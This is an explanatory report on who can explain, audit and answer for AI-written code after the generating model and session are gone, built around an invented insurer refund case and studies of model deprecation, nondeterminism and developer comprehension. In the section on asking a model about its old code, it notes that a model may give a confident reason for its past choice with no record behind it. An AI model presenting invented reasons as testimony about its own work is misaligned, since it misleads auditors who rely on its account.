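# Accountability for AI-written code that outlives the model and context that produced it

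## What survives when the model and the conversation are gone

An AI coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to change software. Given a task in ordinary language, it reads the existing files, writes or edits code and runs it, continuing until the task looks finished. Companies now use code from these agents in systems that bill customers and pay claims. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google and Microsoft both disclosed in 2025 that AI wrote more than 20% of their new code. The share has almost certainly risen since.

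Much AI-written code will stay in use for years after the model and conversation that produced it are gone. A provider may withdraw the model after little more than a year, and the record of the conversation often lasts only a month. This raises the question of who can later understand, check and maintain the code, and answer for what it does.

In an invented but ordinary case, an insurer sells yearly policies and refunds the unused days when a customer cancels. In March 2026, a developer has an AI agent write the refund module. A policy costs €365 and runs from 1 January to 31 December, so each day is worth €1. A customer cancels on 11 April, after 100 full days of cover. The refund is €265 if the day of cancellation counts as unused and €264 if it counts as a day of cover. In the code, `(end_date - cancel_date).days` gives 264, and adding `+ 1` gives 265.

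The module pays €264, and the policy terms leave "unused days" undefined. Over ten years 400,000 customers cancel. If all of them had policies at that price, the insurer has kept €400,000 that it would have paid out under the other way of counting. In 2036 an auditor notices this and asks whether it was a mistake or a decision.

### How an agent makes a change

The work begins with an instruction, perhaps as short as "write a module that refunds cancelled yearly policies in proportion to the time left". The agent's software passes this to the model with some standing instructions. The model only produces text, including requests to use tools, which the software carries out. Google published the list of tools for one of its agents in September 2026. They open a file, replace a range of lines, list a directory, search files by name or content, run a command and search the web. After each request,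 the software adds the result to the conversation, and the model produces its next step from the whole conversation.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, set the process out step by step. At step *k* the model receives a context containing all the earlier messages and generates a response *G*; the environment then returns a result *R*, such as the output of a test. A run of *K* steps is the sequence

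$$\text{opening instructions},\ (G_1, R_1),\ (G_2, R_2),\ \ldots,\ (G_K, R_K)$$

in which each pair holds one response and the result that came back. This sequence is the session. It can be long even for a small job. The three researchers had agents attempt 60,000 repairs of reported bugs and counted 1.88 million tool calls, or about 31 for each attempt.

In the insurer's case, the agent might open the policies table, find an older routine for monthly contracts, copy its way of counting days, write a few tests, and adjust the code until a failing one passes. The €264 could have come from any of those steps, or from the instruction itself.

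A person should then approve the result. The developer reads the changed lines, a colleague may review them too, and somebody records the change in a version control system, usually Git, where anyone with access can see the program before and after each change. Each recorded change, called a commit, has an author, a date, a message describing the change and an identifying code. The amount of review before a commit varies a great deal. Liu and colleagues point to a compiler project at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, in which Claude made 3,957 commits and added nearly 500,000 lines within a few weeks. They think it unlikely that all code produced that fast gets a thorough human review.

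### What the repository keeps, and what disappears

The repository, which stores the files and commits, will probably last as long as the insurer runs the system, since the programmers need it for their daily work. In 2036 it still holds the exact calculation and the tests, one of which may set the expected refund for 11 April at €264. If the agent wrote that test after the code, the test only repeats the choice already made there, so it is not separate evidence of a decision. The commit message might read "Add pro-rata refund for cancelled annual policies", which is accurate but doesn't help the auditor. Some messages also name the AI tool as co-author, but others do not, and Liu and colleagues warn that AI use may leave no reliable trace. For this reason, some projects now keep provenance records, which are data stored with the code about who or what produced it.

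The rest of the session, including the instruction, the list of files the agent read, and the versions it overwrote before the commit, stays outside the repository unless someone adds it. The instruction may have fully explained the decision ("legal wants the cancellation day treated as covered"), or it may have left the matter open, which would also be useful to know.

How long a session transcript is kept depends on the tool and its settings. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the company's *Data usage* gives a standard period of 30 days on its servers for commercial customers, who can also arrange for Anthropic to keep nothing. Claude Code also stores a copy on the developer's machine, for 30 days by default. Developers can extend that period, but only before the transcript is deleted. Under the default settings, the transcript for a module committed on 2 March 2026 would be deleted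 around 1 April.

Complete transcripts are valuable to auditors, but companies have data protection reasons not to keep everything. Anthropic notes that anything passing through a tool is saved in the transcript as plain text, including file contents, command output and pasted text. For the insurer, that could include customers' names and bank details, or a password.

Instructions that a company stores with its AI provider can also be lost. OpenAI let developers keep reusable prompts on its servers, but in June 2026 it announced that it would close the feature on 30 November and told developers to move the text into their own code.

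The developer may leave too, taking the knowledge in their head of why the program is built as it is. The computer scientist Peter Naur called this knowledge the theory of the program.

### How long a model stays available

The refund module is ordinary code and does not call the model that wrote it, so it keeps working after that model is gone. But the insurer can no longer go back to the generating model, meaning the particular version that produced the code. The dates in the table come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, OpenAI's equivalent list, Google's release notes and Google Cloud's model list. For Anthropic and OpenAI, the starting date is the one in the model's technical name.

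| Model | Start | Withdrawal | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | March 2024 | April 2026 | 25 months |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | February 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 months |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | August 2024 | January 2027 | 29 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 months |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 2025 | June 2026 | 16 months |
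| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | October 2026 | 8 weeks |

Most of these models lasted between a year and a year and a half. Anthropic sets a new model's earliest retirement date one year after release and gives at least 60 days' notice. OpenAI gives six months' notice for its general models and three for specialised variants, including some of its coding models. It may retire a preview model with two weeks' notice. If the insurer's agent had run on Claude Opus 4.5, the model would retire on 22 January 2027, about ten months after the commit.

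How a provider withdraws a model also matters. A request to a retired Claude model returns an error. When Google replaced Gemini 3.7 Flash on 8 October 2026, it began automatically routing requests for that model to its successor. Someone who sent the old prompt to the old model name a week later would have received an answer from the successor, and could easily have mistaken it for evidence about the original model.

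Business software has no comparable timetable. Many companies put off replacing their core systems for as long as they can, and banks and government offices still depend on programs in COBOL, a language from 1959. The refund module's ten years are short by that standard, but eight successive models, each lasting fourteen months, could be retired in that time.

### Running the same prompt again

Even if the insurer had saved the prompt and the model were still available, the insurer could not count on getting the same code by running the prompt again.

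A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It calculates the probability of every possible next token, and the software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same input should give the same output, but in practice the output often varies.

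Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the variation in a model's output for the same prompt to how providers run their servers. Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ returns 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 returns 0.1. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. That size depends on how busy the server is, which a customer can't see or control. Occasionally the tiny difference in the result changes which token ranks highest.

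In a chat this might change a word or two, but in an agent's work the change spreads, because everything the model generates becomes part of the context for the next step. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their agents ten times on the same 500 tasks. Runs on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies, and scores still varied at temperature zero. The option to set the temperature to zero is also disappearing. Google deprecated the setting in July 2026, and Anthropic removed it from the October version of its programming interface.

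Anyone who runs a model on their own machines can get more repeatable output. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version of SGLang, a program for serving models, that gives repeatable output with an average slowdown of about 34%. Reproducing an agent's work also requires its tools, including any web search, to return the same results as the first time.

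Better models seem to vary less in whether they solve a well-defined task. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote between 6 and 11 different versions of the code in each experiment. Every version was correct, and they differed in things like variable names and comments. DeepSWE-preview, a weaker model that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five tries, but only 15.5% all five times. *The Illusion of Safety* (2026), a study of security flaws in C++ code, cites earlier work in which ChatGPT's answers to a repeated question varied in correctness as well as in style.

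The refund module's task, by contrast, was not well defined. If the instruction didn't say how to treat the cancellation day, then 264 and 265 are both correct answers, and there is no more reason to expect the same answer twice from a stronger model than from a weaker one. Waseem, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) describe meeting this problem in their own projects in *Vibe Coding in Practice*. They were building a system out of several small services that had to recognise each other's logins. When the AI tool regenerated one of the services, it switched from one standard method of authentication to another, and the services that depended on it began to refuse requests. They had come to rely on a detail that nobody had specified. The paper reports the team's experience and doesn't show how often such failures happen.

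Regenerating the code perfectly would give the auditor a second copy of what is already in the repository. Generating it many times, even if the results vary, might be more useful. If the original model, given the original instruction and files, counted the cancellation day as covered in 95 out of 100 runs, then something in those inputs or in the model's training made that choice likely. An even split would suggest chance. The experiment requires the model, the instruction and the files as they were in March 2026, and it still couldn't show whether anybody at the insurer had noticed the choice.

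### Asking a model about its own old code

The auditor could also give the module to an AI model and ask why the code pays €264. Even the original model, if it were still running, would have no memory of writing the module. Its output depends on its weights, the numbers fixed by training, and on the context it receives in the current session. That context includes the March 2026 session only if someone kept the transcript and supplies it. Later models normally won't have been trained on the session either, because Anthropic does not train on commercial customers' code and prompts unless they choose to provide them. Some agents save notes from one session to the next, but these are ordinary files that help only if somebody has kept them.

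Asked a day later in a fresh session, the model that generated the code is in the same position as any other reader. It can only interpret the code, though its interpretation may be good. A capable model might find that the older routine for monthly contracts counts days in the same way, which would be real evidence of where the €264 came from. The danger is that the model can also write "I left out the cancellation day because the customer was still covered", which reads like testimony, without having any record of the reason.

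### What a preserved model would give an auditor

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote at the time, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, that the steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs. OpenAI's offer is narrower. Some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date.

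Keeping a model's weights doesn't mean letting outsiders use them. Anthropic says it hopes to make past models available again at some point, but so far it has done so only for Claude Opus 3. Although it retired that model on 5 January 2026, paying subscribers can still use it and developers can request access, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic makes no such commitment for other models. Its promise to interview each model before retirement doesn't help the insurer either, since the interviews cover the model's own development and use, not its work for particular customers.

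Even with access, an auditor would gain little from the weights alone. The models of 2036 will presumably read the refund module better than a retired model can. The retired model is specially useful only for repeating the experiment, which also requires the saved instruction and files, and Anthropic's commitment does not cover those. An insurer that wanted to be able to repeat the experiment could use a model with downloadable weights and archive everything itself, including the software that runs it. Thinking Machines Lab points out that a different chip or software version can change the results, so the archive might have to include some old hardware. Few insurers will do all this, and saving the conversation is far cheaper.

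### Explaining, checking, answering and paying

The auditor's question involves explanation, auditability, accountability and liability, which people often confuse. Explaining code requires knowing why it was written that way as well as what it does. Any programmer can see within minutes that the module treats the cancellation day as covered, but perhaps nobody can say why. Code is auditable if someone other than its maker can check what it does and whether it should. The auditor can enter 11 April and get €264, but can judge that figure only against something outside the code, such as a written decision or a settled reading of the policy terms. Accountability is an obligation to explain and justify something to others who can judge it and impose consequences. It falls on people and organisations, so the insurer's head of claims may have to defend the refunds before a regulator without ever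 having read the module. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm. A court might order the insurer to pay back the €400,000 even if the reason for the missing euro stays unknown, while a contractor who remembers the module perfectly may owe nothing. When the session disappeared in April 2026, the insurer lost its best explanation and some of the evidence needed to check the code, but that alone did not release it from accountability or liability for the refunds.

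## What maintainers of old software need to know

Long before AI agents existed, programmers inherited code from people they could no longer ask about it. Research on that problem gives some idea of what the insurer's staff would face in 2036 and how much of it would be new.

### Naur's theory of a program

In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) argued that programmers' main product is knowledge in their own heads, rather than the program text and its documentation, as was commonly thought. By programming he meant fitting a program to some activity in the world, such as cancelling insurance policies. That activity changes, so programming includes changing the program for as long as people use it.

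Naur took the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory in Ryle's sense can do a thing well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Naur argued that a programmer who has the theory of a program can do more than its documents allow, such as explain how each part of the program corresponds to something in the world. *The Nature of Technical Debt in Research Software* (Ernst, Awon and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where nobody made that connection in time. A laboratory's program had swapped two columns of data, which inverted its map of electron density, and five prominent papers had to be retracted in 2006. A program with swapped columns runs as smoothly as a correct one, so finding the error requires knowing what the columns stand for.

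The programmer can also explain why each part of the program is the way it is. When someone asks for a change, the programmer can see what the request has in common with what the program already does, and so where the change belongs. Suppose a new law in 2031 makes insurers treat the cancellation day as unused. Adding `+ 1` to the refund module produces the right refund, but a programmer who knows that the agent copied the calculation from the routine for monthly contracts would check that routine too.

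Naur held that nobody can reduce this sense of similarity to rules, any more than they can write rules for recognising a face, a tune or the taste of a wine. If so, no document can contain the theory, and new programmers have to acquire it by working alongside people who already have it, much as a music student learns an instrument under a teacher.

His main evidence was a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions a computer can run. Group A had written a compiler that worked very well, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. A gave B the annotated code, extensive written design discussion and personal advice, and reviewed B's planned extensions. In several major cases, B had not used facilities that the existing design offered and the documentation discussed at length. Instead, it had proposed patches that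 would have destroyed the compiler's power and simplicity. A's members spotted these cases instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over B's compiler without A's guidance. After about ten years, a member of A learned that the original structure was still visible but that assorted additions had made it entirely ineffective.

Naur considered a program alive while a team that holds its theory controls the changes, and dead once that team dissolves. A dead program may keep running and producing useful results, so its death becomes visible only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. Naur thought it strictly impossible to rebuild a theory from documents alone. He advised a new team to discard the old program text and solve the problem again from scratch, which he expected to take no more work than trying to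 revive the program.

The compiler story shows that motivated readers with good documents can miss a design. It is weaker evidence that recovering a design from documents is impossible, since Naur doesn't report how long B had studied them or whether B would have understood the design with more time. Documents can also describe earlier changes and rejected alternatives, and a skilled reader can learn to recognise similarities from examples. Naur allowed that a new team might build a theory that differs from the original. That may be good enough for a programmer who has to change the refund module, but not for the auditor who wants to know why the insurer paid €264.

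Contrary to Naur, *Knowledge as Code* (2026) argues that the theory has to be kept mainly in the code, since agents carry nothing over between sessions. People can inspect and run code, which they can't do with a theory in a programmer's head. The refund module's code records the calculation but not the reason behind it.

### Why old programs have to change

Naur's argument matters more if people have to keep changing old programs, as the computer scientist Meir Lehman thought they did. The study notes *Laws of Software Evolution* quote his laws in their 1996 wording. Under the law of continuing change, people must continually adapt an E-type program, Lehman's name for one that does a job in the real world, or it becomes "progressively less satisfactory". Under the law of increasing complexity, a program becomes more complex as it evolves unless someone works to prevent it. Matt Rickard's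 blog post *Laws of Software Evolution* has an earlier wording, in which change or decay continues until replacing the system looks cheaper.

David Parnas, an early advocate of designing software for change, described two ways that programs age in a 1994 lecture, *Software Aging*. Some age because their owners leave them as they are. Parnas's own first product, from 1960, would still do its job perfectly if he could find a Bendix computer to run it on, but nobody would want to use it. Others age because of harmful changes, which Parnas called "ignorant surgery". A programmer who doesn't know the original design makes a change that breaks its rules, and anyone who wants to understand the program must then know both the rules and the exception. After many such changes, neither the original designers nor the people who made the changes understand the program, and repairs tend to introduce new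 errors. Parnas had heard of older products with more than 2,000 known, unfixed bugs.

Parnas wanted much better documentation, but found that programmers and managers neglected it because it did not speed up the next release. The documentation they did write was often "about as clear as mud" to whoever had to maintain the code six months later. His lecture draws on his own experience and includes no measurements.

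Deteriorating code structure seems to make AI agents less efficient too. *Disposable Implementations* (2026) cites an informal experiment by a developer, Edwards-Alexander, on a 17,000-line Rust file written by an agent. Reorganising the file without changing its behaviour reduced the input an agent needed to make the same later change by 83%.

### How few people a project depends on

If a program's life depends on the people who hold its theory, it helps to know how many there are. A project's truck factor is the smallest number of developers who would have to be hit by a truck, or quit, before the project was in serious trouble. People worried about this before the term existed. In 1994 an employee of a US government institute posted a fake death notice for Guido van Rossum, the creator of the Python language, on Python's mailing list. The poster had just come from a meeting where the major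 objection to using Python was its dependence on van Rossum.

Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, worked out how to estimate the number from a project's Git history. They give each developer a degree of authorship (DOA) for each file:

$$\text{DOA} = 3.293 + 1.098\,FA + 0.164\,DL - 0.321\,\ln(1 + AC)$$

*FA* is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise, *DL* is the number of changes the developer made to it, and *AC* is the number that everyone else made. Suppose the insurer's developer created the refund file and made five changes to it, and a colleague made two. The developer scores 4.86 and the colleague 3.05. To count as an author, a developer needs at least 3.293 points and more than three quarters of the file's top score, so only the file's creator qualifies. The method then repeatedly removes the developer who is an author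 of the most files. It stops when the remaining developers are authors of fewer than half the files, and the number of removals is the truck factor.

Among 133 popular projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, 65% had a truck factor of one or two. The result depends heavily on which files are counted. Homebrew, a program for installing software on Macs, had a truck factor of 250 with its thousands of installation recipes included and 2 without them. The researchers also surveyed developers of 67 of the projects. In 84% of valid answers, developers agreed at least partly with the list of main authors, but only 53% agreed at least partly with the truck factor.

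### What happens when those people leave

In *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019) found that 315 of 1,932 popular GitHub projects (16%) had lost all their truck-factor developers at least once. They counted a developer as gone if that person's last commit came at least a year before the project's most recent one. Of these losses, 59% fell within a project's first two years. In 128 of the 315 projects (41%), new main developers took over, usually just one person. The other 187 received a median of 126 further commits, from minor contributors.

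From Naur's account, one would expect rescuers to have worked with the old team. In 52% of the recovered projects, all the new main developers had contributed before the loss, but in 41% they were all newcomers whose first commit came afterwards. This is evidence against the strictest form of Naur's claim, although some newcomers could probably still reach the people who had left. The researchers emailed 144 rescuers, and 33 replied. They most often said that friendly and active owners or members had helped, while only two mentioned clean and well-designed code. Lack of time was the most common barrier, and only three people cited lack of experience. However, everyone in the survey had succeeded, so it would not include developers who gave up because they couldn't understand the code.

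*Myth* (Nourry, Kondo and colleagues, 2024) repeated the study on 36,464 projects, including much smaller ones. Almost 90% had lost their main developers at least once, and only 27% of those attracted a new one. Popular projects probably keep and replace developers more easily, which would explain part of the gap between 16% and 90%. The newer study also appears to count projects where all work had stopped, which the earlier method would usually miss.

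Both studies cover open-source software, where volunteers are free to leave. An insurer pays its maintainers, and some developers in the 2019 survey thought the truck factor mattered much less for projects backed by a company.

Government agencies also pay their maintainers, and many depend on old systems. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviews the systems most in need of replacement or renewal, most recently in *Information Technology* (2025). GAO asked 24 agencies for their three most pressing cases each, scored the 69 it received on 16 attributes such as age, running cost and security risk, and picked the 11 that scored worst. These were between 23 and 60 years old, and five were over 50. Eight used outdated programming languages, and seven were running with known security weaknesses. Two systems at the Treasury run on COBOL and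 assembly language, which fewer and fewer people have the skills to support.

In GAO's podcast *Which Critical Government IT Systems Are Most In Need of Modernization?* (2025), Kevin Walsh, who presented the review, explained that old systems often cost more to maintain because the staff who knew how to maintain them have retired or left. Agencies are still slow to replace these systems. Of the ten on GAO's 2019 list, agencies had modernised three by February 2025, and four were on the new list. The oldest system, at the Defense Department, had no modernisation plan. Savings from modernisation also take time. GAO's *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026) reports that one federal fund had put about $1.03 billion into 68 projects by June 2025, and that 11 of them had so far saved a total of $13.5 million.

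GAO chose extreme cases and counted languages and security flaws, but it did not test whether anybody still understood the code. Its list does show that large organisations can depend for decades on software they find hard to change.

### Is AI-written code legacy code from its first day?

Human-written code usually loses the people who understand it over months or years. Some programmers argue that nobody understands AI-written code from the start. *Disposable Implementations* reports a version of this argument by Piccoli, who extends Naur's argument to coding agents. When an agent settles the details of a design without telling the developer, the program "becomes legacy immediately upon creation", since neither of them understands it. Krouse (2025), in *Vibe code is legacy code*, defines legacy code as code that nobody understands and makes a similar case about vibe coding, the AI researcher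 Andrej Karpathy's term for building software with AI while forgetting that the code exists.

LeadDev's *Why AI is both the problem and the cure for legacy code* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from a different definition, the programmer Michael Feathers's, in which legacy code is code without tests. It notes that AI tools rarely write tests unless asked. The article describes a man with ten paying customers for an app he had built with AI, who was afraid to change it in case he broke it. Tests would have helped him. But coding agents now often write tests as they work, and a refund module with a test that expects €264 would not count as legacy code under Feathers's definition, even if nobody could say why customers get €264. The argument from Naur is more serious for the insurer.

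That argument's first premise is that people can change code safely only if somebody holds its theory. Its other premises are that the agent that wrote the code is unavailable, nobody recorded the agent's reasons, and no person holds the theory. If all of these are true, the code is legacy code on the day it is committed.

How much of a theory maintainers need depends on the code and the change. Krouse points out that vibe-coded software becomes legacy only if someone has to maintain it, and happily uses the method for throwaway apps. Some large changes to lasting software also need little theory. According to LeadDev, Airbnb used a language model to convert about 3,500 test files from one testing tool to another. A program took each file through small steps and retried any that failed, and people finished the last 3% by hand. The work took six weeks instead of the estimated year and a half.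 Software could check most of it because the tests were meant to keep doing the same job. No automatic check would have settled how to count a cancellation day, because the answer depends on something outside the code.

By default, maintainers cannot consult the agent that wrote the code. Human authors leave too, but seldom on the day they finish, and former colleagues can sometimes still reach them. The developer who instructed the agent also normally stays on after the commit. Losing the agent therefore matters most when that developer never knew, or never thought to ask, details such as how a module counts days.

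Whether anyone recorded the reasons depends on working habits. The insurer could have saved the conversation or written two sentences about the cancellation day, but Parnas's complaints show that human programmers rarely did even that. Researchers now call missing or outdated reasons "intent debt". A human programmer who writes nothing down usually remembers the reasons for a while, whereas a new AI session starts with no memory of the old one.

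The most important premise is that no person holds the theory. Wheeler (2026), in *The Substrate Collapse*, argues that writing code used to force its author to understand it, at least briefly, so authorship in Git was a fair sign of knowledge. A person who merges an agent's code leaves the same record whether they understand it fully, partly or not at all. In the insurer's case, the developer's score of 4.86 would be the same whether they had studied the file closely or never opened it. Wheeler thinks adjusting the formula for time spent on review would not help, because the commit record does not contain the missing information. A module can therefore have a true truck factor of zero while the usual method gives a value of one.

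Wheeler also points out that a developer may have a deep theory of a module from reading it and reasoning it through, without having written any of it. So whether the premise holds for a piece of AI-written code depends on what people did before they merged it. Wheeler therefore predicts that teams with a healthy truck factor but poor measured understanding will fail to resolve incidents in ways the truck factor doesn't predict. The paper presents no data of its own on this and leaves open how to measure understanding across a whole team.

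### Code that runs without anyone who understands it

Even if the refund module is legacy code from the start, it may work for decades. Federal agencies still depend on systems whose original staff have left, and Naur accepted that dead programs can be useful. Changing them is harder, and GAO's findings suggest it is slow and expensive.

The comparison with old systems also flatters AI-written code, because users of the old systems had years to find mistakes, and in the early years many of the makers were probably still there to fix them. *Maintainability in the age of coding agents*, a blog post about long-lived software, similarly argues that once people have reviewed and tested AI-written code and it has survived real use, it has a quality that a new version lacks. By 2036 the refund module would have been in use for ten years. But use exposes only the faults that somebody notices, and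 400,000 customers had little reason to question a refund of €264.

Naur's advice to throw away a dead program and start again is much easier to follow when an agent can write a replacement in minutes. LeadDev quotes the cofounder of a digital agency who often has to rewrite clients' AI-built prototypes from scratch. But *Disposable Implementations* warns that an agent working without the original design concept can repeat the same mistakes. A rewrite of the refund module would run into the same gap in the policy terms.

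### The developer as the holder of the theory

A developer who directs the agent closely may come to hold the theory, in which case the code is not legacy on its first day. Krouse treats vibe coding as a spectrum, where the more of the code someone understands, the less they are vibe coding. For serious projects, Krouse endorses Karpathy's advice to keep the AI on "a very tight leash" and use each step as a chance to learn. *Using AI agents in long-lived software projects*, by the same blogger as the maintainability post, warns that people who lack this understanding are "rubber-stamping diffs", or approving changes they can't judge. It adds that nobody can meaningfully maintain 30,000 new lines of dense AI code a day.

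At the insurer, a developer working this way would have asked how the module treats the cancellation day, put the question to the claims department and told the agent the answer. None of Naur's three abilities requires the developer to have typed the code. Wheeler suggests looking for abilities people can demonstrate, such as predicting the program's behaviour on new inputs or finding where a change belongs. The insurer could have tried this in March 2026 by asking the developer, without running the module, what refund a customer cancelling on 11 April would get, and why. Experiments have begun to measure how well developers understand code an AI wrote for them.

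Even if a developer passes such a test, the insurer has only one person who knows the module. Most of the open-source projects in the 2019 study also had a truck factor of one, so closely directing an agent can make AI-written code about as safe from the loss of a maintainer as those projects. If the developer resigns in 2028 without teaching anyone else, the module becomes legacy code.

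## Whether developers understand code an AI wrote for them

When an auditor questions the refund module, the insurer will probably turn first to the developer who accepted it, and that developer can answer for the code only if they can explain it. Naur expected programmers to hold a program's theory because they had built it. Several recent experiments have tested how much developers understand when an AI writes the code. Most suggest some loss of understanding, but its size depends heavily on what the researchers compared.

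### Cognitive debt

Developers have started to call this missing understanding cognitive debt. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the gap that builds up between what a person or team understands about a piece of software and what they need to understand to do their present or future work on it. By this definition, the size of the debt depends on the job. A developer who knows only that the refund module pays customers in proportion to the time left can safely reword the refund letter, but can't tell an auditor why the cancellation day counts as a day of cover. The size also depends on the team, because a gap in one person's knowledge does little harm while a colleague can fill it.

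Researchers collected 76 sources published between February 2025 and September 2026, mostly articles and blog posts by people who build software. In these accounts, gaps in developers' understanding stay hidden as long as the code works and the tests pass. Developers discover them when they have to change the code, explain it to someone or deal with a failure. One writer describes a repair that takes ten minutes when somebody understands the system and four hours when nobody does. Others write about engineers who avoid the parts of a system they no longer trust, or about work piling up on the few people who still know those parts.

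The writers blame developers' poor understanding of AI-written code on the speed at which AI produces it, deadline pressure, and reviews that shrink to checking that the tests pass. AI-written code also tends to look polished, and one developer admitted that this made it seem fine before they had examined it. Some of the writers doubt that AI created the problem, since developers have always copied code they only half understood, but they think AI has made it bigger.

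The review shows what practitioners complain about, but not how common the complaints are. It deliberately omits frequencies because people who write about AI online may be unusually keen on it or unusually hostile. The number of articles peaked in March 2026, a month after a blog post by the software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey popularised the term "cognitive debt". Storey is one of the review's nine authors, and her *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) discusses cognitive debt alongside shortcuts in the code and missing reasons. The review excluded articles that merely restated her position, but the remaining writers may still have influenced one another.

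For *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 116 professional developers in Bangladesh. Of these, 93.1% agreed that an AI had solved a problem for them that they could not explain afterwards, and 99.1% had accepted AI-generated code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. The figures give a rough idea of how widespread these experiences are, but don't show how often they happen.

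### Searching for planted errors

Developers can misjudge their own understanding, so surveys can only partly show whether they understand code. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) tested understanding directly with 35 students, academic staff and professional developers who knew at least basic Java. The study used three small programming tasks: removing the last line break from a text, converting percentages to grades, and calculating an invoice from customer type and order size. Each participant wrote one program by hand, produced another with an AI chat, and read only the task description for the third.

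The researchers varied which task went with which way of working, and in what order. Participants read each task description before learning how they would do the task, so that nobody would skim it expecting AI help. They also thought the study was about code quality and efficiency. If they had known they would be tested on their understanding, they might have studied their programs more closely than usual. Each program had to pass the researchers' tests before the participant could move on.

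The experimenter then planted errors in the finished programs using mutations, small changes that leave a program able to run but make it do the wrong thing. Some mutations added or subtracted one, and others reversed a condition, swapped a plus for a minus, or replaced one category of customer with another. Each participant's own two programs received four mutations. A ready-made solution to the third task received five, so that participants couldn't stop once they had reached an expected number. Participants marked every error they could find, using the task description but no outside help. Someone who knows how a program should work ought to find the errors faster and miss fewer of them.

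| Program | Planted errors found | Time spent searching | Estimated seconds per error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 32.5 |
| Produced with the AI chat | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s | 41.6 |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 87.2 |

Participants spent 20% less time searching their hand-written program than the one they had produced with AI, and found 11% more of the errors. These two figures simply compare averages. The researchers tested for statistical significance only on the combined measure in the last column, time per error, using a model that accounts for the task, the order and each participant's skills. Participants needed 21.7% less time per error in hand-written code. If there were no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 4% of the time (p = 0.043). That passes the usual 5% threshold, but the true reduction could plausibly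 be anywhere from 1% to 38%.

The difference between AI-assisted and unseen code was much clearer. Participants found errors about twice as fast in a program they had produced with the AI as in one they had never seen, even though they had written little of it. This is evidence against the view that nobody understands AI-written code even when it is new, at least for programs this small.

The AI also saved participants about ten minutes per program, far more than the half minute that weaker understanding added to their search for errors. They took an average of 14 minutes 31 seconds to produce a program with the chat and 24 minutes 41 seconds by hand. But they missed an average of 0.8 of the four errors in AI-assisted code, compared with about 0.5 in their own. In a refund module, a single missed error can affect every customer who cancels.

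Participants' understanding varied with how they used the AI. In an unplanned analysis, the researchers measured the share of lines in the final program that came from the chat and the share of words in the task description that participants had copied into their prompts. Participants with a higher share on either measure took longer to find each error, and high shares on both were associated with a further slowdown. Ten participants said they had checked the generated code only superficially, and one said, "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self."

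The experiment differed greatly from work on an insurer's billing system. Each task required only one method (a named block of code), and the search for errors followed in the same session. Participants used a chat window to work with Qwen3-32B, a model the researchers ran on their own computers with its reasoning mode switched off. When the researchers gave the model only the description of the grade task, its first attempt was wrong in all ten trials. Someone using a coding agent in late 2026 would have much less to fix. Oertel and colleagues point out that a stronger model might therefore leave developers with less understanding, or with more if its code is closer to what they expect.

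Searching for errors also partly tests memory. Participants said they recognised 59.3% of the errors they found in their hand-written code because they remembered the original, compared with 34.3% in the AI-assisted code. The task description always defined what counted as an error, whereas the insurer's developer may have had nothing that specified how to count the cancellation day.

### Why the experiments disagree

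Other studies have found larger losses in understanding, or none. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) reported one of the largest. In its experiment, 54 computer science students built a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. Half used an agent that edited their code directly. The others used a chatbot that gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. All the students then answered 12 questions about their own program without seeing the code, such as which functions it contained, what a given part was for, and what would happen if that part changed.

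The agent users finished faster and built better games, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions, conventionally a large effect. The students then had to add features to their own games using only the limited chatbot. The agent users did slightly better at this, but they had started from better code, and they did worse once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the first version. During maintenance, good AI-written code can therefore partly make up for a developer's poor understanding of it.

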